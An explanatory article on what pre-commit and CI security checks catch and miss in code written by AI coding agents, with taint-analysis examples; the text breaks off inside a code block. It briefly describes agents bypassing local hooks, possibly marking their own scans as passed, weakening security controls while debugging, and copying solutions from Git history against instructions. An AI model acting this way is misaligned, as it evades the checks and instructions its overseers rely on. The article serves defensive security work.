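# What pre-commit and CI security checks catch and miss in code written by AI agents

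## How automatic checks sit between a coding agent and the codebase

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and proposes finished changes to a codebase with little human direction. Teams that use one mostly keep the automatic checks they already had for human programmers, which search each change for security flaws before it joins the shared code. A check that can stop the change is called a gate. Three types of tool do most of this checking. A static analyser looks for flaws in source code without running it (vendors call this static application security testing, or SAST). A secret scanner searches for passwords, keys and tokens left in the files. A dependency audit, also called software composition analysis (SCA), compares a project's third-party packages with published lists of vulnerable versions.

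Automatic checks are older than coding agents, but teams now rely on them more because agents write more code than people can review. According to GitHub, agents already rank among the top contributors in many organisations by number of proposed changes. The security vendor ArmorCode surveyed 200 senior security and technology leaders, and 40% picked the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*). How much of that review the checks can replace depends on what they scan, where they run and which flaws their rules describe.

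### An agent's commit with five faults

Consider a web service on which small businesses look up invoices, place orders and pay. A developer asks a coding agent to add a search box, a page that shows a single invoice, an order form and card payments. The agent writes the code, runs the project's tests, which pass, and records everything as one commit, a saved set of changes. The commit contains five faults:

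1. The search function builds its database query by pasting the user's text into the query string.
2. The invoice page returns whichever invoice matches the number in the web address, and no code checks that the invoice belongs to the person who asked for it.
3. The order form accepts a negative quantity.
4. A settings file contains the live key for the company's payment provider.
5. The package manifest, the file that lists the third-party packages a project needs, names a PDF library at a version with a known vulnerability.

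### From the task to the merge

How an agent's changes reach the shared code varies between products. According to GitHub's documentation, its own agent, Copilot cloud agent, works in a temporary environment where it can change code, run automated tests and run linters, which are programs that flag style errors and simple mistakes.

Before the agent completes its proposal, several security tools check the new code. GitHub lists its static analyser CodeQL, a comparison of newly added packages with its Advisory Database, and a scan for secrets. A separate AI reviewer also examines the code. If one of these finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it, but GitHub does not promise to block the proposal at this stage if the fix fails. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), the code, package and secret checks now also cover agents from other companies that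 work inside GitHub repositories, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The checks are on by default, but a repository's administrators can turn off individual tools, for instance because CodeQL takes too long on a large project, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026).

An agent that runs on a developer's own machine usually makes the commit itself, using Git, the program that records the code's history. A team can place its earliest check at this step with a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs on that machine before it records a commit. According to Git's handbook, the script inspects the snapshot about to be committed, and Git abandons the commit if the script exits with an error code. A hook can run anything from a spelling check to a secret scanner, but in practice it has to be fast because the author of the commit waits for it every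 time.

The agent then sends the commit to the server on a branch, a separate line of development, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared codebase that can be checked and reviewed before merging. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, can push to only one branch. It opens its pull request as a draft and cannot mark the draft as ready, approve it or merge it. The developer who gave Copilot the task cannot approve the pull request either, so if the team requires an approval, a second person has to review it.

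On the server, continuous integration (CI) builds, tests and scans each proposed change. CI starts automatically for most colleagues' pull requests, but for Copilot's, by default, a person must first click a button to approve the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the company treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project because CI jobs may have access to tokens and secrets. Administrators can now waive the approval, which gives the agent quicker feedback but exposes those credentials to code that nobody has looked at.

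After the CI jobs have run and a reviewer has approved the change, somebody merges it. The target branch's settings determine whether a failed scan blocks the merge.

### Why it matters where a check runs

A pre-commit hook is optional for whoever controls the machine, who can skip it by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command. Git does not copy hooks when someone clones a repository. According to Git's reference manual, Git also ignores a hook file that lacks permission to execute, and a configuration setting can point Git to a different hooks directory. An agent with command-line access can use any of these ways to avoid a hook. It may do so without bad intent, because an agent told to finish a task may treat a failing hook as an obstacle. Git's handbook recommends enforcing policies on the server.

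The author of a change can't skip checks that run on the server. A server can run its own hook when a push arrives and refuse the whole push. Hosting services like GitHub usually use a required status check, which is a CI job that must pass before a change can be merged into the branch, whoever wrote it. GitHub advises companies to send agents' pull requests through the same gates as everyone else's and lists exempting agents as a mistake to avoid.

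A required check can still have gaps, depending on its settings. GitHub's *About protected branches* states that the check's status must be "successful, skipped, or neutral", so a scan that the CI configuration skipped satisfies the rule just as a clean scan does. Administrators are exempt unless someone changes the setting to include them. Any person or program with write permission can also set the result of any check, unless the team has named one app as the only valid source. In principle, an agent with a developer's access token could therefore mark its own scan as passed. The agent must not have write access to the rules or the settings that enforce them.

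Local checks are still useful because a hook can stop a password before it leaves the laptop, which no check on the server can do. The server's check covers what happens afterwards, including, as Pogorelec notes, changes that reviewers commit to the pull request.

Some server-side findings are only advice. GitHub offers a rule that blocks a merge based on static analysis results. According to GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, the rule applies when a required tool has raised an alert of a severity the team chose, has not finished its analysis, or is missing from the repository. The last condition covers a case that a skipped status check would miss. By contrast, GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes a scanner that uses a language model and shows its findings next to CodeQL's, but these findings "cannot block pull request merges". AI Scan covers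 languages that CodeQL does not, including PHP, so if the invoice service used PHP, GitHub's own analysis of its source code could only warn the reviewer.

### What a check reads and what a pass means

The tools read different material, and a fault outside that material cannot trigger a report.

| Check | What it reads | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Source code, often the whole repository | No rule matched the code |
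| Secret scanner | In a hook, the snapshot about to become a commit; on the server, often the full history | No text matched a known or suspected credential |
| Dependency audit | The package manifest, and the lock file that records exact versions | No package version matched an advisory that the team's settings count |

A tool that scans the whole repository may still block merges only for some of the problems it finds. GitHub's merge rule counts an alert only if every line it identifies is in the diff, the set of lines that the pull request adds or changes. An alert that also points to older code does not block the merge. This is reasonable for a team with thousands of old alerts, which could otherwise block every merge, but it means that a passing check does not cover the whole resulting program.

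Secret scanning has to include old commits, because a key deleted in today's commit remains in yesterday's. GitHub's *Secret scanning* therefore covers the entire Git history on all branches. The package check inside a Copilot session covers only newly added packages. It looks for malware reports and for vulnerabilities rated High or Critical on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, so the check passes if the PDF library's vulnerability is rated Medium.

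So a pass means only that no rule fired, and the code may still contain flaws for which the tool has no rule. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes conventional static analysis as comparing code with known vulnerability signatures, which works for common problems but tends to miss complex ones. It also notes that many security failures come from system configuration, authentication processes, infrastructure and user behaviour, none of which appear in the source code.

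The rules draw on shared catalogues with similar names. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) numbers *types* of flaw. Building a database query from untrusted text is CWE-89, SQL injection. Letting a user reach someone else's record by supplying its identifier, as the invoice page does, is CWE-639, and writing a key into a file is CWE-798. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers *individual* vulnerabilities in particular products. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. An advisory is a published record that certain versions of a package have a known vulnerability, often with a CVE number attached. Static analysers typically label their findings with CWE numbers, while dependency audits check package versions against advisories. Many weaknesses have a CWE number but no rule that detects them reliably.

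### How to measure what a check catches

Every verdict of a check falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a real flaw that the tool reports, and a false positive (FP) is a report about code that has no such flaw. A false negative (FN) is a real flaw that the tool misses. Sound code that draws no report is a true negative (TN). Two ratios summarise the result:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

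precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws.

Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 functions, of which 50 contain a flaw. It reports 40 functions, and 30 of those reports are right. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of functions classified correctly, is a poor measure for security tools. This scanner's accuracy is 97%, but a scanner that never reported anything would still be 95% accurate.

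Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 functions contain a flaw. If the same scanner still finds 60% of flaws and raises a false alarm on about 1% of sound functions, it will report 3 real flaws and 10 or 11 false alarms, and its precision drops to about 22%. Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of flawed samples than ordinary code does, so a tool's precision can be much higher on a test set than on ordinary code.

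A team is more likely to notice a false positive than a false negative, because a false positive at a gate stops good work and someone has to spend time on it. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on the use of static analysers. Over two-thirds of them cited false positives as a recurring complaint, nearly twice as many as cited the next problem, poorly presented output. The most common remedy was to investigate each report by hand and put the false ones on an ignore list. Some of the papers describe teams that used their tools less and less until the tools served no purpose. With a false negative, the check passes, the change merges, and nobody learns of the error until someone finds the flaw by other means.

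To count false negatives, a researcher needs ground truth, an independent record of which samples are flawed. The simplest way to get one is to have people read the code and label it. Human labels can cover any type of flaw, including a missing ownership check, but reviewers disagree and overlook flaws, and any flaw they overlook can't be counted as a miss.

A working exploit is stronger evidence of a flaw and is hard to dispute. The researcher runs the program, attacks it, and records a flaw if the attack succeeds, for example by fetching another customer's invoice. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, because a different attack might have worked, so this method tends to undercount flaws. It also requires a program that runs, which rules out many code fragments.

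The remaining source of ground truth is the history of repairs. When developers fix a vulnerability, the versions of the code just before and just after the fix form a pair, and a good tool should flag the first but not the second. A tool that flags both has probably reacted to something they share, such as a database call, and its report would have counted as a catch in a test set without the fixed versions. The pairs contain only vulnerabilities that somebody found and repaired, so a high score on them is poor evidence of how well a tool detects the types of flaw that usually go unnoticed.

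## Which security flaws coding agents introduce

Scanners are much better at finding some types of flaw than others. A static analyser may find most SQL injections and not a single missing ownership check, so the share of flaws it catches depends on which flaws the code contains. If w_c is the share of all flaws that belong to class c, and r_c is the tool's recall on that class, then the tool's total recall, summed over all classes, is

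R = Σ w_c r_c

In a made-up example, an analyser catches 70% of injection flaws and no others. If injection accounts for 60% of all flaws, the analyser's overall recall (R) is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it misses 58 flaws in every 100. If injection accounts for 10%, R is 0.07, and the same analyser with the same rules misses 93 in every 100.

Code can be safer even when R is lower. Suppose a human team writes 60 injection flaws and 40 others, while an agent doing the same work writes 4 injection flaws and the same 40 others. The analyser's recall falls from 42% to about 6%, yet fewer flaws get past it, about 41 instead of 58. But the gate now adds little protection, because it stops only about 3 flaws instead of 42.

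### Small applications built from scratch

In December 2025 the security startup Tenzai had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three web applications. The prompts described the required functions but gave no security guidelines. According to the talk abstract published by AppSec Day Israel (2026), Tenzai examined the 15 codebases with three static analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep and Snyk), attacked the running applications with AI agents, and had people verify every finding. The abstract lists 70 vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* lists 69. Neither account breaks the total down by method, so the test shows what kinds of flaw agents write but not how many a static analyser in CI would have caught.

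None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw. XSS lets an attacker's text run as a program in another user's browser. The agents consistently used parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the text can't change the command. They often failed to clean up text that could cause XSS, but the frontend frameworks they used made it harmless. The invoice service's search box pastes text into a query, which on this evidence is the flaw an agent is least likely to write in a small new application.

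The order form is more typical. SecurityWeek reported that four of the five agents wrote code that accepted negative orders when the prompt did not say that quantities must be positive. All five introduced server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, which may include machines on the company's internal network.

Authorisation was weak too, although Tenzai's prompts specified who could do what. The agents mostly handled simple rules but failed as the rules became more complex. *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin*, xhack-net's blog summary of Tenzai's original post, gives two examples. Codex wrote an order page that checked ownership only for users with the role "shopper", so users with other roles could read anyone's orders. Claude Code wrote a delete function that checked ownership for logged-in users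 but skipped the check for anyone not logged in.

Tenzai's researchers worried most about protections that the agents never tried to add. Almost none of the applications limited login attempts, and none had working protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website submits requests in a logged-in user's name.

DryRun Security found a similar pattern when it had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a family health app and a racing game, feature by feature, through pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability, and the scans reported 143 issues. Broken access control appeared in both applications from all three agents, mostly as sensitive operations that anyone could call without logging in. Every codebase also defined a rate limiter, which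 caps repeated requests, but no agent connected it to the application. A reviewer who searched for the rate limiter by name would have found it and might have assumed that it worked.

Tenzai and DryRun both sell products that compete with conventional scanners, so they benefit commercially if agents write the kinds of flaw that those scanners miss. Both used their own products to find the flaws they reported. DryRun's figures need particular caution because the scanner it sells produced the count.

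In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application in 12 separate sessions, half with the Python framework FastAPI and half with the JavaScript framework Next.js. They then tested the results with 33 scripted attacks that had fixed pass and fail conditions. These tests found failures, but static analysers and dependency audits found nothing in any session. Neither agent added login rate limiting in any session, or the standard security headers, which make a browser restrict what a page can do. In two of Claude Code's three Next.js sessions, the upload function accepted a program file even though the prompt had allowed only two data formats.

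The framework affected scores more than the agent did. On tests of the stated requirements, both agents scored 92–96% with FastAPI and 73–75% with Next.js. Ong and Vikati attribute about half the gap to checks that FastAPI supplies automatically. The mix of flaws therefore depends partly on the team's framework.

### Features added to real projects

Agents more often work on existing software, which has more code to understand and more ways to go wrong. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SusVibes, a benchmark first released in December 2025 that tests agents on tasks built from past vulnerability fixes in open-source Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing what software should do and leaving the code to an agent.) For each task, the researchers took the code from before the fix, removed the whole vulnerable feature, and had a language model write a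 request for it. The agent then had to write the feature again. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether the old vulnerability had come back.

The published version has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code. SWE-agent, an open-source agent framework, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code most often, on 57% of tasks. Its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions contained the vulnerability. Telling the agent which CWE type to avoid raised the 11.8% to only 15.1%.

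Insecure code can look ordinary. In one case, an agent wrote a password check for the web framework Django that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The function gave the right answer, but an attacker could measure the difference in response time and work out which usernames exist.

Newer models do better on these tasks. Endor Labs, another security vendor, reruns them on commercial agents and removes copied solutions. Copying was common at first. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reported that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used the projects' Git history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. The best secure score on Endor's leaderboard was 17.3% in April 2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4%, with working code on 87.2% of tasks (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

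OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was close behind, with 34.1% of its solutions secure and 82.1% working. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) calculated that about 42% of each model's working solutions were also secure, so most still contained the flaw. That is roughly twice the rate of the best-known result in the original study, though Endor's scoring differs and excludes some tasks with unusually strict tests.

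*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest breakdown by type of flaw. It turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, the agent fills in a function in one task, writes whole files in another, and rebuilds a large part of the project in a third. The instructions never mention security, and hidden tests attack the running program. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six models tested, writing code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks. The table combines the results of all six models.

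| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities in the benchmark | Attempts both working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation (loading stored objects unsafely) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% |
| SSRF | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to what each defence requires. A programmer can often see the need for a bounds check from the few lines around it, and careful code includes one anyway. Deciding which data to withhold, or which addresses a server must not contact, requires a policy that the instructions never stated. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but SSRF and information exposure stayed near the bottom for all the models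 they retested.

Agents avoided injection less often here than Tenzai's result would suggest. About a third of attempts avoided operating-system command injection by passing arguments as a list, but almost none avoided code injection, in which the program runs the attacker's text as code. Agents may have learned the standard defence against SQL injection without learning to avoid injection in general. The tasks are also harder, because Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects.

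These percentages measure how often agents write a particular flaw when a task gives them the opportunity. They can't serve as the weights w_c in the recall formula, which also depend on how often such opportunities come up in ordinary work. Injection would account for the largest share of failures in this benchmark, mainly because its designers included 40 injection vulnerabilities. Estimating the weights requires code that wasn't written as a security test.

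### How much injection remains

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) studied open-source applications in which at least 90% of both the commits and the lines came from Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors examined each application four times, and another agent tried to confirm the reported flaws with harmless probes. Two of the researchers then checked the remaining flaws and kept only those that both considered exploitable.

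The researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Broken access control was the largest category, with 28.6% of the total. Injection came second with 16.8% and affected 54% of the applications. Authentication failures made up another 14.8%. Among flaws rated Critical or High by the researchers, access control accounted for about 34% and injection for about 19%.

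This is the strongest evidence that agents still write injection flaws. It does not directly contradict Tenzai's findings, because the injection category includes XSS and other forms as well as SQL injection, and nearly half of the cases were in frontend code. The applications also came from many different users, who had often revised them over days or weeks, whereas Tenzai's agents worked from one carefully written set of prompts.

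*Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), a smaller study, found less injection. Claude Code built six small web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a list of security requirements added. Static, dependency, dynamic and manual tests produced 75 confirmed findings, including 11 access control flaws and only 4 injection flaws. However, 48 were misconfigurations, and some of those came from the test containers that Andročec supplied, not from the agent's code. Without the misconfigurations, injection rises from 5% of the findings to 15%, so the share of each type of flaw depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a flaw. The findings also depend on what the user asks for, since the added requirements cut them from 51 to 24 and left none rated High or Critical.

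The imaginary analyser above, which finds 70% of injection flaws and nothing else, would catch about 4% of all flaws in Andročec's full count and about 12% in Deng and colleagues' count. Real analysers also have rules for some misconfigurations and weak cryptography, so these figures illustrate how the mix of flaws affects recall and are not estimates for any product.

None of these studies had human programmers build the same applications, so they can't show how much the mix of flaws differs between human and agent code. Deng and colleagues did compare their results with industry figures from OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web application risks. Injection seemed relatively more prominent in the agents' code, but they warn that the two datasets differ too much for a precise comparison.

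They also traced 110 flaws to agents applying a protection in one part of the code but not in others. One agent wrote a check for valid access keys and attached it to a new group of pages, but left 11 older request handlers open. Another 100 flaws came from debugging, when an agent got rid of an error by weakening a security control. In one application, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second login route with a password written into the code. Flaws like these can enter through a small commit made for reasons unrelated to security, and the change removes the error that prompted it.

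## How taint analysis follows untrusted data, and where it loses the trail

Of the five faults in the agent's commit, static analysers are best equipped to find the SQL injection in the search function. They mostly look for it with taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program's code. A taint rule has three parts. The *source* is where untrusted data enters, such as a web request. The *sink* is an operation that this data must not reach unchecked, such as a database call that runs whatever text it receives. The *sanitiser* is code that makes the data safe. The analyser reports a flaw if it finds a path from a source to a sink with no sanitiser on it.

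### The algorithm

The analyser first parses each file into a syntax tree, a nested record of the statements and expressions in the code. It then uses the trees to build a control-flow graph for each function, which links every statement to the statements that can run next. It also builds a call graph, which links every call to the functions it might run.

Next, the analyser works out which variables can hold untrusted data at each point. Call these variables tainted. For a statement s that assigns an expression e to a variable x, let IN(s) be the set of tainted variables just before s and OUT(s) the set just after it:

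IN(s) = the union of OUT(p) over every statement p that can run just before s

OUT(s) = (IN(s) − {x}) ∪ {x} if e is tainted

OUT(s) = IN(s) − {x} if e is not tainted

The expression e is tainted if it contains a source or a variable in IN(s), unless a sanitiser has cleaned that part. A statement that assigns nothing leaves the set unchanged. The analyser reports a flaw at a sink if the relevant argument is tainted.

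All the sets start empty, and the analyser recomputes them until nothing changes. One pass may not be enough, because a loop can carry taint from its last line back to its first. The process always ends, because the sets only grow and a program has a limited number of variables.

The union in the first line makes the analysis cautious. If one branch of an `if` taints a variable and the other doesn't, the analysis treats the variable as tainted after the branches meet, even if no real run could take the first branch.

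When a function is called, a tainted argument taints the matching parameter inside the function, and a tainted return value taints the result of the call. If the analyser doesn't have the function's code, as often happens with libraries, somebody has to write a model that describes how data moves through the function. Models also specify which library functions are sources or sinks.

GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes taint tracking from ordinary data flow, which follows a value only while it stays the same. In `y = x + 1`, taint tracking follows `x` into `y`, but ordinary data flow does not. Detecting SQL injection requires taint tracking because the user's text becomes part of a longer string.

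### The search query, line by line

Suppose the agent wrote the search function in Python using the Flask web framework. The listing leaves out the condition that limits the search to the user's own company.

```python
1  def search():
2      term = request.args.get("q")
3      pattern = "%" + term + "%"
4      sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer LIKE '" + pattern + "'"
5      return db.execute(sql).fetchall()
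```

If a user types `' OR 1=1 --`, the quotation mark ends the search text early, and the rest adds a condition that is always true. The database then returns every invoice. The analyser finds the flaw like this:

| Line | Tainted variables afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `term` | `request.args` is a source |
| 3 | `term`, `pattern` | The expression contains `term` |
| 4 | `term`, `pattern`, `sql` | The expression contains `pattern` |
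| 5 | No change | `sql` is the query text of `db.execute`, a sink, so the analyser reports a flaw |

The usual repair changes two lines:

```python
4      sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer LIKE ?"
5      return db.execute(sql, (pattern,)).fetchall()
```

This is a parameterised query, in which the question mark is a placeholder and the user's text is a bound parameter. Line 4 now contains no variable, so `sql` is clean. `pattern` is still tainted and still reaches `db.execute`, but as the second argument. A well-written rule treats only the first argument as the sink, so the analyser reports nothing. A rule that treated the whole call as the sink would wrongly flag the repaired code.

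Like the repaired search, the invoice page correctly passes the user's input, here an invoice number, to the database as a bound parameter. The flaw is that the code never checks whether the invoice belongs to that user.

### Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL

All three of these widely used analysers can report the faulty search function, but they work differently.

Bandit, a free tool for Python, does no taint analysis. According to PyCQA, which maintains it, Bandit builds a syntax tree for each file and runs plugins on the tree's nodes. Its *B608* plugin looks for SQL-like strings built with `+`, `%`, `format` or an f-string. Line 4 matches, and Bandit reports it with low confidence. It would report the line even if `pattern` were a fixed word, because the plugin doesn't check where the inserted text came from. The latest Bandit release listed on piwheels is 1.9.4, from February 2026.

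Semgrep does have taint rules, which users write as code patterns. This one would catch the search function:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: search-sql-injection
    mode: taint
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: User text reaches an SQL query
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: request.args.get(...)
    pattern-sanitizers:
      - pattern: int(...)
    pattern-sinks:
      - patterns:
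          - pattern: db.execute($QUERY, ...)
          - focus-metavariable: $QUERY
```

The last line limits the sink to the query text. The rule treats `int(...)` as a sanitiser because a whole number can't contain SQL commands.

Semgrep's free Community Edition follows data only within a single function, according to Semgrep's *Perform cross-file analysis*. The commercial edition, Semgrep Code, follows data between functions in the same file by default, and a team can also turn on analysis across files. Cross-file analysis runs only on full scans, not on the faster scans that examine just the changes in a pull request. Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB of memory per processor core for it. If preparation takes more than 5 GB in total, or the scan runs longer than three hours, Semgrep switches by default to analysing each file separately.

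CodeQL turns the whole program into a database, and its rules are queries over it. It can follow data within one function or through the entire program. GitHub notes that whole-program analysis takes longer, so query authors should narrow their sources and sinks. For some languages, CodeQL also has to compile the project first, and the build can fail. GitHub released version 2.27.2, part of the current series, in October 2026.

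| Tool | Across functions | Across files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | No data flow | No data flow | Reports on harmless string building |
| Semgrep Community Edition | No | No | Misses flows that leave a function |
| Semgrep Code | Yes, within a file | Optional, on full scans, for some languages | Memory and time on large projects |
| CodeQL | Yes | Yes | Building the database and longer analysis |

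These differences matter as soon as the agent tidies its code by moving the query into a separate file:

```python
# routes.py
def search():
    return find_invoices(request.args.get("q"))

# invoices.py
def find_invoices(term):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer LIKE '%" + term + "%'"
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()
```

No single function now contains both the source and the sink. With the rule above, neither Semgrep Community Edition nor a Semgrep Code pull request scan reports anything. CodeQL can still follow the text from one file to the other. Bandit still reports the query because its check doesn't depend on finding the source. A Semgrep user could write a rule that treats every function parameter as a source, but that would produce many more false alarms.

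### How a flow gets lost

Even an analyser that covers the whole program can lose a flow. One common reason is a library or framework with no model. In this C# example, the framework Razor Pages passes the search text to the function as a parameter:

```csharp
public void OnGet(string q) {
    var sql = "SELECT * FROM Invoices WHERE Customer LIKE '%" + q + "%'";
    results = connection.Query(sql);
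}
```

If the analyser doesn't know that `q` comes from a web request, it won't mark `q` as tainted or follow it. CodeQL had this gap until version 2.26.0 (July 2026). According to GitHub's announcement, that version added parameters like `q` as sources, which let the SQL injection query find flaws that involve them.

A missing sink has the same effect, because the tainted data reaches a function that isn't on the list. An unknown function along the path does less harm if the analyser treats its output as tainted whenever an input is, as Semgrep does by default. But this doesn't cover functions that write their result into one of their arguments. For example, the C function `strcpy(query, text)` copies `text` into `query`, and Semgrep needs an extra rule, available only in the commercial edition, to carry the taint from `text` to `query`.

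An analyser can also lose a flow when the program chooses which function to call at run time:

```python
report = getattr(reports, request.args["kind"])
return report(term)
```

The call could run any function in the `reports` module, depending on what the user sends. The analyser can link the call to all of them, which creates paths that may never occur, or to none, which loses the real one. Sometimes an analyser fails to resolve a call even though the code names the function. For example, Semgrep's cross-file analysis doesn't handle some cases of a common JavaScript pattern, in which a file defines a function and exports it later:

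```javascript
function getTerm(req) { return req.query.q; }
module.exports = getTerm;
```

Variables that share an object cause similar trouble:

```python
parts = ["SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '"]
extra = parts
extra.append(term + "'")
sql = "".join(parts)
```

`extra` and `parts` are two names for the same list, so the user's text ends up in `sql`. The simple assignment rule above never taints `parts`. To catch this, an analyser must also work out that both names refer to the same object.

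Data that the program stores and reads back later is harder still. Suppose the invoice service lets users save a search:

```python
# When the user saves a search
db.execute("INSERT INTO saved (id, term) VALUES (?, ?)", (n, term))

# When the user runs it again, days later
row = db.execute("SELECT term FROM saved WHERE id = ?", (n,)).fetchone()
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + row[0] + "'")
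```

The first statement is safe because it uses bound parameters. The last one is an injection flaw, but the algorithm misses it because the text passed through a database table, and the algorithm follows data only through variables and calls. A rule can treat everything read from the database as untrusted, but it will then also flag values that only the company's own staff can set.

A hop to another service or language breaks the path in the same way. Here a JavaScript server puts the search on a queue, and a Python program picks it up:

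```javascript
queue.publish("searches", { term: req.query.q });
```

```python
def handle(job):
    db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + job["term"] + "'")
```

CodeQL analyses each language separately, so neither analysis contains the whole path. If the second program had received the search as an ordinary web request, CodeQL would probably still have found the flaw, because it treats every incoming web request as a new source. It needs a separate source model to do the same for messages from a queue.

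Sometimes the analyser follows the flow correctly but stops at code that it wrongly counts as a sanitiser. Many rules identify sanitisers by name:

```python
def sanitize_input(text):
    return text.strip()

sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + sanitize_input(term) + "'"
```

`sanitize_input` only removes spaces from the ends of the text, but if a rule lists it as a sanitiser, the analyser treats the result as clean. Rules can also apply a real check too broadly. Semgrep describes an older way of writing rules that treats a variable as safe everywhere after a call to a checking function. If the program later puts new untrusted data into the same variable, Semgrep reports nothing.

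Finally, the analyser may not read the file at all. If the invoice service used PHP, the same flaw would look like this:

```php
$rows = $db->query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" . $_GET['q'] . "'");
```

GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks* lists what CodeQL can analyze, which is C, C++, C#, Go, Java, Kotlin, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Ruby, Rust, Swift and the workflow files of GitHub's CI system. The list omits PHP, shell scripts and Terraform, a language for configuring cloud servers. According to GitHub (2026), CodeQL versions 2.24.0 and later also skip, by default, any JavaScript file whose lines average more than 200 characters. CodeQL treats these files as minified, meaning compressed by a program for delivery to browsers.

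### GitHub's AI Scan and the gaps in CodeQL

AI Scan, the language-model scanner that GitHub runs alongside CodeQL, covers some of the code that CodeQL can't analyse. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (July 2026) introduced it for parts of a codebase that "previously had no native scanning coverage", and it became generally available in October. Besides PHP, shell and Terraform, it covers Dockerfiles, which describe how to package a program with everything it needs. It also covers JSP and Blazor, which are used to build web pages in Java and C#. CodeQL supports both languages, but not every framework that uses them.

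According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the scanner runs only if the pull request changes code in a language or framework that CodeQL doesn't cover. So if CodeQL loses track of a data flow in the invoice service's Python code, AI Scan doesn't check that pull request again.

GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, from 28 October 2026, describes a version that scans a whole repository and also finds issues "that rule-based analysis can miss in languages CodeQL already covers". GitHub is acknowledging that CodeQL misses some flaws even in languages it supports, but the announcement doesn't list which types or give detection rates.

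The repository scan can't block a merge, because someone has to start it and it examines the latest commit on the default branch, after the code has been merged. It has a fixed time budget and concentrates on the code that seems most likely to contain vulnerabilities, so it may skip other code.

According to Pogorelec, AI Scan also checks pull requests for flaws in business logic. GitHub's documentation describes a narrower range. Under broken access control, it mentions path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the intended folder), cross-site request forgery and unsafe redirects, but not missing ownership checks.

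### Which gaps agents may widen

The studies of agent-written code in the previous section did not record why an analyser missed a particular flow, so what follows is inferred from how agents work.

Files that the analyser doesn't cover are probably the most important case. An agent can write a shell script, a Dockerfile and a Terraform configuration in the same session as the application, even if nobody on the team knows those languages well. One reason GitHub gives for adding its AI detections is AI's effect on the range of languages and frameworks in modern repositories.

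Weak sanitisers with convincing names also seem more likely in agent-written code. A function called `sanitize_input` may be as incomplete as the unconnected rate limiters that DryRun found. If a rule already treats functions with that name as sanitisers, the analyser will miss the flaw.

Missing library models could be a bigger or smaller problem in agent-written code than in human-written code. Agents often use popular frameworks, and CodeQL has models for Flask, Django and FastAPI. But there are no ready-made models for the team's own wrappers or for framework features released last month. Whether code uses stored data and message queues depends mainly on how the team has designed its system, and there is no obvious reason why an agent would use them more than a human programmer.

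### Why the same analysis raises false alarms

The approximations that lose real flows also create false ones. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from a set of Java test programs, shortened here:

```java
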